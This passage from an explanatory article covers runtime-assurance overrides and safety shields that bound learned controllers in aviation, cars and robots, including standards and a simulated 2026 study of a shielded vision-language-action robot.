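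Hess and colleagues say the third factor can reach zero in theory, but only if engineers know the possible disturbances, states and inputs completely and measure them accurately. They call this an idealisation.

This arrangement is attractive for certification because the proof covers only the monitor and the safety controller, not the advisor. Aviation has a standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, published in 2021), which describes runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The advisor may be a commercial product not developed to aerospace standards, but the runtime assurance components must meet design assurance requirements. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and several research organisations, explained the thinking behind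 the revision while it was under way. The standard's title still referred to unmanned aircraft at that stage, but the published version covers aircraft systems in general.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also looking at the learned component itself, and in 2025 it proposed a first general framework for AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the framework covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the trained advisors described so far, for a later extension. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. If an advisor behind an override counts as safety-related, it would not be allowed to keep learning in service, even though the override's proof would still hold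 if it did.

For cars, Hess and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires logic that supervises an AI function and limits what it can do, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. They expect safety filters to reduce testing, but say nobody has yet established by how much. Proving that a safe set is correct can take as much work as validating the controller it is meant to guard.

The safety proof for a hard override still holds after engineers retrain the learned controller. With cost shaping alone, they would have to gather new evidence that the new policy is safe.

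### Advisors that use cameras and language

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs a short sequence of robot movements. The images contain millions of pixels but no list of the distances and speeds needed to define a safe set. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore give the override its own description of the robot and its surroundings.

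At each decision, the advisor and two other sources propose 16 candidate movements. A learned model predicts how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision, and combines the predictions in one weighted score. A shield with no learned parts then rejects every candidate that fails any of eight checks. Some of these examine the space the robot would sweep through, its joint limits and balance, and whether it could still stop afterwards. The robot carries out the best-scoring candidate that remains. If none remains, it stops, backs up, asks for new candidates or calls a person.

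The learned score can therefore affect only the choice among permitted movements. Zhong, Liu and Wang considered putting a very large collision penalty in the score instead, but argue that no finite penalty would be enough. The penalty is multiplied by the predicted probability of a collision. If a collision is certain but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, even a penalty of 1,000 subtracts only one point.

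They compared the designs in simulation on ten manipulation tasks, with 600 runs for each design.

| Design | Task completed | Collision | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With learned score | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Shield, random choice of candidate | 31% | 7% | 22% |

The shield prevented more collisions than the learned score did, but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the score to the shield raised the completion rate by seven percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. It also further reduced collisions from 4% to 3%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

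A shield with a complete model would have prevented every collision, so the remaining ones must be contacts that its checks failed to predict. The same shield missed more of these contacts when the robot chose its movements at random, because poorer choices led to more situations that the checks did not cover.

The learned model reportedly missed 14% of collisions at a threshold meant to catch 90% of them. That figure may be unreliable, because random guessing at the same threshold reportedly missed 88%, when it should have missed about 10%.

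The shield is also much faster than the learned parts. It takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 1.4 cm in that time. A full decision takes 590 milliseconds, and the same robot covers 59 cm during a full decision. The controller doesn't wait for the learned ranking, so a slow network connection makes the robot less capable but doesn't weaken the checks.

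Zhong, Liu and Wang list hazards that the shield can't cover, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. They have not tested the system on a real robot.

When the sensors can't determine the state, a shield can permit only a cautious set of actions. Könighofer and colleagues say this can preserve the guarantee for machines that observe only part of their surroundings. A robot that can't tell a glass door from an open doorway would have to stop in front of both.

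A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language can also fail in many ways that have no geometric definition. None of the eight checks would stop it from putting a metal bowl in a microwave, as long as it moved smoothly and touched nothing on the way. To forbid this with a hard rule, the shield would have to recognise a metal bowl and a microwave, and its guarantee would then depend on another learned classifier.
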